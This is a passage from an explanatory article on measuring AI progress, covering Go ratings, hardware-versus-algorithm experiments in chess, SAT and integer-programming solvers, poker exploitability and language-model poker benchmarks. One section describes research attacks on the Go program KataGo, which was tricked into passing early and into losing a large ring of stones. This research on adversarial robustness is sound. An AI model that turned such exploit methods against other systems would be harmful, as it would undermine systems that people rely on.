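Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135 instead, a difference too small to matter. The sources differ more on its lead over humans. *Truth From Zero* puts it over 1,500 points above the best player, while Thompson and colleagues' figures imply a lead of 1,335 because they compare it with a later, higher-rated champion. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs, so its lead over people is as uncertain as that of chess engines.

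### Was AlphaGo a sudden break?

Silver and colleagues noted that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was one of them, and in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut had suggested it might take a hundred years. But other forecasts were much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who works on poker programs, said it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed the field systematically, so these forecasts are only anecdotes.

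The handicap record supports Yamashita's view. Zen beat a top professional with four stones in 2012, and a program that improved by one stone a year from there would have reached even games in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo looked early mainly because progress had been slow from 2012 to 2015.

The jump from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan looks much bigger in Elo points than in ranks. The gap of about 1,200 points equals 14 years of progress at 84 points a year, although the two figures come from different rating scales. In ranks, Fan Hui was perhaps one stone stronger than the amateur who had beaten Crazy Stone. But AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui sets only a lower limit on its strength, so the size of the jump in stones is uncertain.

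Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in February 2016 that much of AlphaGo's jump in performance came from resources. The smallest version that DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was rated around 2200, only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, was rated well above 3000. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) uses Brundage's graph of these versions to argue that exponential growth in hardware produced at best linear growth in Elo.

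Brundage also noted that about 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas individuals or pairs had written most of its rivals, and that AlphaGo learned from a large collection of games played on KGS. Other programs were also starting to use neural networks. Facebook's Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage still thought AlphaGo was impressive, but said that comparing it with a hobbyist's program on a small cluster could not show how much the methods had improved.

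This is a good argument about the Fan Hui match, but hardware alone would not have been enough. In 2008, MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores and still received a nine-stone handicap against a professional, although the cores were older and the machine had no graphics chips. Thompson and colleagues attribute only about half the variation in Go programs' strength to computing power.

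The argument works less well for AlphaGo Zero. It learned from self-play alone, which Brundage had written would be more impressive, and it used far less hardware than the version that beat Lee Sedol. Programs therefore caught up with the best humans close to when the long-run trend implied, but the gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, about 2,000 points in two years, was far faster than any before it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had taken over 30 years to get from beginner level to the top of the human range.

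### KataGo and the limits of a rating

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, made similar strength widely available. It learns through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, but far more efficiently. By 2024 it was the strongest open-source Go program.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer scoring rules. After the team blocked this, the next version let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

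The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

An Elo rating can't represent this. A score of 97.3% implies a lead of over 600 points, which would make the attacker by far the strongest player in the world. The formula gives each player one number and assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones. A rating is therefore a poor guide to results against an opponent who has searched for a weakness. Gailly and Müller had found the same thing with much weaker programs.

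People can use the ring attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine stones. Still, the weakness was hard to find. Go players had used KataGo for about three years without discovering it, and training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

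The weakness has been hard to fix. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, still beat the resulting program in 81% of games at a lower search setting. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots rarely exploits them, so training does little to correct them.

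## Experiments that separate better hardware from better algorithms

Ratings in chess and Go rose partly because computers became faster and partly because programmers found better methods. The two effects usually can't be separated using a rating list, since each new leader tends to combine a new program with a new machine. To separate them, researchers have run new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware, played a program against itself at different speeds, and fitted a line through many past results. In chess, the estimates of hardware's share of the improvement range from about a quarter to almost 90%. These approaches measure different things, so the estimates would still differ somewhat even with perfect data.

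### Why one percentage is not enough

The clearest illustration comes from SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula of true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on both a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

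| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any solver in the group solved it, both combinations solved 124 problems. The researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

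Hardware's share of the total gain depends on which upgrade comes first, because each upgrade adds more when the other is already in place. The new computer lets the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. Out of a total gain of 138, hardware's share is therefore 20% if the computer is upgraded first and 70% if the solvers are.

MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solver competition, was the best of the six solvers on the new computer but the worst of the three modern ones on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because its programmers tuned it for modern hardware.

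In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano treated adaptation to bigger computers as a separate category of progress. He proposed two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. The first runs the old engine on its original hardware and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to catch up. In his made-up example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power. Software progress is then a factor of 100 or 10,000, depending on the match, and the difference comes from adapting to bigger machines.

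### Chess programs at different speeds

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, ran an early version of the self-play test by varying Belle's search depth. Regan reports a gain of about 200 Elo per level before returns diminished. If each level takes six times the work, that is about 77 Elo per doubling of speed. The test measured the effect of speed on one program, but not the effect of better programming.

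Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran a much longer version in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Hippke started with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine rated 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move, and played it against a copy with half the time. Hippke then halved the time again, for twelve halvings in all.

| Positions per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
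|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The individual steps are noisy, with a chance error of at least 20 points for the top ones, which rest on about 100 games each. The overall pattern is far too large to be chance. The rule of thumb of 60 or 70 points per doubling holds only in the middle of the range, and the range differs by engine. The gain fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per move for Houdini 3 and about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

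In 1983, Belle had a master's rating of about 2250 and examined around 160,000 positions a second, or nearly 30 million per move at three minutes a move. Stockfish 8 had a similar rating when it examined only 8,500 positions per move. The ratio of over 3,000 is a rough measure of how much software had improved, because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

Hippke matched these speeds to old processors to find out when ordinary computers could have beaten the world champion. The first attempt, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz PC from 1994. The 2021 version used Stockfish's measured speeds on old processors and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the software of their day didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.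 Regan describes a similar result from 2014, when a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

Whether a newer algorithm beats an older one can depend on the computer. Hippke estimated that the neural chess engine Leela would need about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach an Elo rating of 3000 on a slow 1990s processor. On modern hardware, neural engines can beat traditional ones.

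### Old chess programs on new computers

Testing old programs on new hardware is harder, because they often lose too heavily for the gap to be measured. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows only that the gap was at least roughly 1,100 rating points.

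Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors had become about eight times faster over those years. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points with eight times the computing power, but it needed about 32 times to match Stockfish 13, so eight years of hardware progress was not enough to make up for the older software.

The gap between the versions depends on the opponents. It was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the engine play each other, but 379 on a rating list with many different engines. Hippke divided 189 points by each figure and credited computing power with 30% to 50% of the progress.

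This calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps appear to come from tests at equal speed, so they would measure software alone. The total gain would then be the software gap plus the 189 points from hardware, and hardware's share would fall to between 23% and 33%. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the ladder suggests that extra speed helps less in slower games.

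### The regression and its limits

Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues used historical records and reached a very different conclusion. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 chess programs and found that ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The same method applied to 104 Go results gave 246 points.

They also reported R², the share of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for, which was 0.88 in chess and 0.49 in Go. They took the chess figure to mean that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

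A high R² can't support that split, because hardware and software both improved over time. Suppose faster hardware adds 20 Elo points a year, better software adds another 20, and computing power grows tenfold every decade. Each tenfold increase then coincides with a gain of 400 points, and the line fits with an R² of 1, even though hardware produced only half of the gain. The fit would be just as good if software had produced all of it. The lower R² in Go doesn't prove that algorithms mattered more there, since noisy ratings and uneven progress also lower R².

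The regression and Hippke's test therefore conflict less than they seem to. They give similar estimates of the gain from doubling hardware speed, about 73 points from the regression's slope of 242 and 63 points for Stockfish 3. They differ because Hippke could measure the software gain directly, while the regression attributes to hardware any software gain that rose in step with it. Hippke's test also covers only eight years, in which Stockfish improved unusually fast.

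Two rising trends can produce a misleading correlation, so Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in rating with changes in computing power from one observation to the next. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was still associated with a gain of 209 points. In chess the associated gain dropped to 93 points, with an R² of 0.03, and was no longer statistically significant. The chess result leaves little support for the figure of 88%. It doesn't show that hardware was unimportant, though, because this is a demanding test when ratings are noisy and programmers need time to take advantage of new machines.

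Their main argument that computing power caused the progress doesn't depend on these statistics. Engineers tested the effect of extra computing power before buying it, and the owners of these systems spent heavily on larger computers. This is good evidence that more computing power helped, but it doesn't show how much progress would have happened without it.

### Integer-programming solvers

Companies use linear programming to find, for example, the cheapest way to supply a set of shops from several warehouses. A harder version, mixed-integer programming, requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. The software has been sold for decades, so researchers can test old versions against new ones.

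Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers available at the start and end of that period. They estimated the hardware gain by running old code on both a Pentium III and a modern desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. Better algorithms added a further speedup of about 9 times in linear programming and 50 times in mixed-integer programming, for combined speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

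The speedup varied enormously between problems. On one problem, the new software and computer together were 33 times faster than the old. On another, a run that had taken 32 hours took less than three seconds, a speedup of almost 44,000 times. None of the old solvers could solve a further 149 problems within a 24-hour limit, and the researchers examined these separately. They pointed out that they could have produced any speedup they liked by including more such problems and allowing more time.

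The relative importance of hardware and algorithms also changes over the life of a problem. According to Koch and colleagues, a previously unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable because of better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, after which any further speedup comes mostly from hardware. A test set full of easy problems will therefore make hardware look more important.

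Robert Bixby, who headed the solver company Gurobi, compiled a longer record by comparing successive solver releases on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020) reanalyzed his comparison in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Speed on 1,892 problems doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of several hundred thousand times. They note that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains, although his time limit of 30,000 seconds per problem made the early releases look faster than they were and so understated the progress.

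The curve is smooth partly because it averages many problems. Even so, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one release brought an almost tenfold speedup. That release introduced cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any valid whole-number ones. The mathematics behind cutting planes had existed for years before programmers put it into the software.

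Whether algorithms outpaced hardware depends on how the hardware gain is measured. Hernandez and Brown put it at about 1,500-fold over Bixby's 21 years, based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup from 1991 to 2015, but also a hardware speedup of about 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. Running identical code on old and new computers, as Koch and colleagues did, avoids this problem but leaves out gains from parallel processors and other features that old code can't use.

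Solvers have continued to improve. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates a combined speedup of a thousand to a million times in mixed-integer programming since the early 2000s. Developers have also begun to use graphics chips effectively for linear programs, which none of the leading solvers did in 2020.

### Training image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation it took to train a neural network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, EfficientNet could be trained to that accuracy with 44 times less computation. Training efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law implied an 11-fold hardware gain over the same seven years.

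OpenAI's list of records includes a 4.3-fold reduction in training computation in September 2014. The next record was MobileNet's 11-fold reduction in April 2017, and three more came by May 2019. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

The measured gain depends on choices in the experiment. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

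Because the measure holds accuracy at the 2012 level, it also leaves out the progress that larger computers made possible. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, far more than the 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same period. Chips did not improve nearly that much, so most of the growth came from using more of them for longer. The measure also excludes the advance that made AlexNet possible, because it starts only once a network has reached the target accuracy.

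### Gains that grow with scale

The same issue affects estimates for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain by removing individual improvements from small transformers and measuring how much more computation the weakened networks needed.

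Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements cut compute by only a factor of 7.9, because some of their effects overlapped. Even combined with other innovations from the literature, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

The transformer's measured advantage over LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, grew with the performance required, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

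If the gap between two methods widens with scale, bigger training budgets alone can make algorithms seem to improve. A developer whose budget grows every year, and who compares each year's transformer with an LSTM trained on the same budget, will measure a larger algorithmic gain each year even if nobody has changed the transformer since 2017. The developer would measure no gain if the comparison were with the first transformer instead.

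The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments on networks with at most 29 million adjustable weights. The widening gap is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly. It also means that developers with small budgets gained much less from the same inventions than developers with large budgets.

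## Poker programs measured against perfect play

Chess and Go ratings only compare programs with one another, but in two-player poker, researchers can sometimes calculate how far a program is from perfect play. In limit Texas hold'em, the smallest poker game that people play competitively, that distance fell from about 300 units in 2007 to just under 1 in 2014. The exact calculation isn't feasible for larger poker games, so the evidence there comes mostly from match results, which are a poor guide to the distance from perfect play.

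In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. At the start, one player must make a bet called the big blind, and another must bet half as much, the small blind. Limit games fix the size of every bet, while no-limit games let players bet anything up to all their chips.

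### Hidden cards and the true zero

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player takes it. This isn't true of moves in chess. Any competitive poker strategy includes bluffs, but a player who always bluffs is easy to beat, and if a player bets big only with the best possible hand, opponents learn to fold. A poker program therefore has to coordinate its action probabilities across all the hands it could be holding.

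Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of perfect play. If a player chooses each option at random a third of the time, no opponent can do better than break even on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In any two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average as long as the players alternate positions.

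Exploitability is the amount a strategy would lose, on average, to an opponent who knows its probabilities (though not its cards) and responds perfectly. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of the two forced bets, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017).

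An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, which gives the scale a known endpoint that few other AI records have. Ratios are also meaningful on this scale, unlike on the Elo scale. A program with an exploitability of 100 mbb loses half as much to a perfect opponent as a program at 200 mbb.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs since 2007 have found their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization. The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the program's current strategy earned on average. The program keeps a running total of each action's regret and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, a rule called regret matching.

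Suppose a program starts rock-paper-scissors with equal probabilities, and the opponent plays paper and then rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against paper in round 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Regret (the strategy averaged 0) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff against rock in round 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Regret (the strategy earned −1) | +1 | +2 | 0 |
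| Total regret after two rounds | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The probabilities swing wildly at first. But if two copies of the program keep playing each other, each copy's average strategy over all rounds approaches one third for each option.

Poker needs a separate set of totals for every decision point, meaning every combination of private cards, shared cards and earlier bets that a player can face. The method then works as follows:

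1. Two copies of the program play each other, at first choosing at random.
2. At each decision point, the program calculates what every available action would have earned against the other copy's current strategy.
3. It subtracts the current strategy's average earnings and adds the differences to the running totals.
4. It sets new probabilities by regret matching.
5. After many repetitions, it averages the strategies from all the rounds.

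In counterfactual regret minimization, "counterfactual" refers to the actions the program didn't take. The method's memory use grows in proportion to the number of decision points, whereas the memory use of linear programming, the best earlier method, grew with the square of that number.

### From toy games to Cepheus

In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) traces the size of the games that researchers could solve. In 2003 researchers used linear programming to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em, which was enough to build the first competitive program.

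| Year | Game | Decision points | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, invented for research | 3.94 million | Linear programming |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold'em | 38 billion | Counterfactual regret minimization |
| 2014 | Full two-player limit hold'em | 13.8 trillion | An improved version, CFR+ |

The figures for 2005 and 2014 leave out situations that differ only by symmetry, such as swapping two suits. The size grew by a factor of 3.5 million in nine years, doubling about every five months. Better methods made much of this growth possible, but the last step also took 200 computers.

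Much of the work went into the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 with limit hold'em. Entrants solved a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands, then used the result in the full game. The University of Alberta built many of the leading programs, including Polaris, which narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007. Polaris narrowly won another in 2008, which Bowling and colleagues call the first meaningful win against professionals.

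In 2011 a faster algorithm made it practical to calculate exploitability for limit hold'em, so researchers could measure the older programs. The table also shows how much each program lost in two million hands against Cepheus, Alberta's program from 2014.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
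| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

When Polaris beat the professionals, a perfect opponent could still have won 235 mbb a hand against it, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win. The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was far more exploitable because its builders had solved the game in separate pieces that didn't fit together properly.

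Exploitability fell by almost two thirds from 2007 to 2011, and then by a factor of more than 100 in three years. The drop from 106 to 37 is fairly clear evidence of algorithmic progress, since CFR-BR used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011. Cepheus used the full game, and its calculation made 1,579 passes through it over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

CFR+ also resets negative regret totals to zero, so the program returns to an action that once looked bad as soon as it proves useful. In the example above, rock's total would have started round 2 at 0 instead of −1 and finished it at 1, so the program would have played rock a quarter of the time in round 3.

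Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a remaining error of 0.986 mbb is too small for a person to detect. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a perfect opponent would need an edge of roughly

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or 1 mbb,

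to be ahead after that lifetime with 95% probability.

### Contest programs with large weaknesses

The contest version of no-limit hold'em has over 10^160 decision points, compared with about 3 × 10^14 for limit hold'em before removing symmetries. Contest programs therefore grouped hands and considered only a few bet sizes, so they might treat a bet of $101 as $100. Nobody could calculate their exploitability, so researchers judged them by their results against one another.

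Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to set a lower limit on how much a perfect opponent could win from a poker program. Their attacking program, local best response, had access to the target's probability of choosing each action. After every action by the target, it used these probabilities to calculate how likely the target was to hold each possible hand. It then chose the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. This is a crude way to play, but a perfect opponent must win at least as much.

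Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand from every contest program that Lisý and Bowling tested, over four times what those programs would have lost by always folding. Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 contest, lost 4,020 mbb a hand, and third-placed Act1 lost 3,302. In the contest, the top three had beaten one another by fewer than 24 mbb a hand. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't available for the study, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

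Contest results therefore did not measure how close a program was to perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player and so looks just as good, but loses every round to an opponent who plays paper. The contest programs computed fixed strategies in similar ways and did not search for each other's mistakes, so their matches could miss such weaknesses.

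A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a program's exploitability than a successful one. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand distinct but was built with only a few bet sizes. When the attacker used only those sizes, the attacker lost 536 mbb a hand, although an exact calculation showed that the program was exploitable for 90 mbb a hand in that restricted game. When the attacker used other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb a hand.

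### Separating skill from luck

Luck dominates short poker matches. In 2015 the no-limit program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 80,000 hands, which were too few to establish whether the humans were better. The error margins that Moravčík and colleagues report for a later match imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, distinguishing an edge of 50 mbb per hand from chance would take almost 900,000 hands.

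Researchers reduce this number by subtracting luck they can identify. Suppose a program's position is worth 1 big blind on average over the possible last cards, and the actual card raises its value to 3. The standard method, AIVAT, subtracts 2 from the program's result. It makes a similar correction for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities are known. These corrections average to zero over many hands, so they don't favor either side even if the estimated values are poor.

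Better estimates remove more of the luck. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a threefold cut in the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands are needed. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a small program's estimates cut the standard deviation by 68%, less than the 85% that Moravčík and colleagues achieved with DeepStack's own estimates.

The estimates have to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using hands from a six-player experiment. They tuned the estimates to the data and made all 14 participants appear to win over 2,000 mbb a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

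### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, computed its strategy during play instead of storing a complete one. At each decision it worked out a new strategy for the next part of the hand, and a neural network estimated what every possible private hand would be worth after that. Chess engines similarly search ahead and then evaluate, but DeepStack also had to track which hands it could plausibly hold and what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand.

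Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method approaches an equilibrium as the network becomes more accurate and the calculation runs longer. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, so the proof no longer applied. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb a hand to DeepStack. This result is encouraging, but local best response failed similarly against the exploitable program above, so DeepStack could still have had serious weaknesses.

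In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online for 44,852 hands. DeepStack won by 486 ± 40 mbb per hand after adjustment for luck, and by 492 ± 220 without it. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount.

The size of the win reflects the opponents as much as DeepStack. Two of the players who finished lost about 1,000 mbb a hand, more than they would have lost by folding every time. The top prize was only 5,000 Canadian dollars, and Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals weren't specialists in the two-player game.

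In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four poker specialists, who were competing for shares of $200,000. Libratus beat each of them and won by 147 mbb a hand overall, a result with a probability of about 0.0002 if the two sides had been equal.

Libratus combined a precomputed strategy for the whole game with fresh, more detailed calculations late in each hand. Overnight, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its human opponents had used but its strategy had left out. The precomputed strategy alone roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 contest winner, while the version with fresh calculations won by 63 mbb. In a poker game small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, responding to unexpected bets with fresh calculations instead of rounding the bets cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb. Libratus's exploitability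 in the full game is unknown.

### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

With more than two players, the zero on the scale loses its meaning because a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly. If each player independently picks a different one, they can end up bunched together. Equilibria are also much harder to compute for three or more players.

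Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat strong humans at six-player no-limit hold'em. Their program, Pluribus, learned by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it searched a short way ahead and assumed that each player could then continue in any of four styles, which discouraged it from relying on one predictable plan. Its training would have cost about $144 on rented computers. It played on two processors, compared with the 1,920 that AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol.

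In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, facing five players each day from a pool of 13 professionals. Its luck-adjusted win rate was 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. Without the adjustment, it lost chips, according to Kim and Sandholm. Brown and Sandholm calculate that a program with no real edge would do at least this well with probability 0.028. This is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was better than the group, but far weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

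In a second experiment, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook (2019), which helped develop the program, reports that three players lost an average of 23 mbb. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this game, lost only 5 mbb with a standard error of 10, so he may have been as good as Pluribus.

### After the contests

The annual contest ended in 2018 with Slumbot as its last champion. Brown and Sandholm didn't release Pluribus's code because people play poker for money. Later programs handle a wider range of poker games. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, built one that handles different stack sizes, tournaments and tables with more than two players. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands.

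Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used the company's program to test language models at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools. These are some of the luck-adjusted results from March 2026:

| Player | Loss per hand (mbb) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
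| Always folding | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

OpenAI's models went from much worse than folding to within 160 mbb of a very strong program in under three years, though the error margins are too wide to rank the leaders. Even GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they were of the same suit. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often failed to act on their own reasoning and lost to traditional poker algorithms.

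These losses don't measure exploitability, because GTO Wizard's program plays a fixed strategy close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent's habits. Provost and colleagues found that the models rarely vary their play with a given hand, and think an opponent who looked for such predictable patterns could win far more. Tournaments between chatbots are even less informative about exploitability. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day event against eight others, as described in TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, but the result ranked the models only against one another.

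## Speech recognition error rates in government evaluations

In a 1997 government test on telephone calls, the best speech recognizer had an error rate of 35%. By 2017 the best systems had error rates between 5% and 6% on similar calls, about as good as professional transcribers. The early results are unusually strong evidence because a neutral agency scored every group on recordings that none of them had heard. The 2016 and 2017 results are somewhat weaker evidence because companies scored their own systems on a test from 2000.

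### Word error rate

To test a recognizer, someone first transcribes the recording word for word. Software then lines up this reference transcript with the recognizer's output and counts the differences. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

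Suppose a speaker says "I think it was in the spring" and the recognizer prints "think it is in the the spring". It dropped "I", replaced "was" with "is" and added a second "the". That makes three errors in seven spoken words, an error rate of 43%.

The word error rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. If a caller says only "right" and the recognizer prints "all right then", it has made two insertion errors for one spoken word, a rate of 200%. Printing nothing would give a lower rate, 100%.

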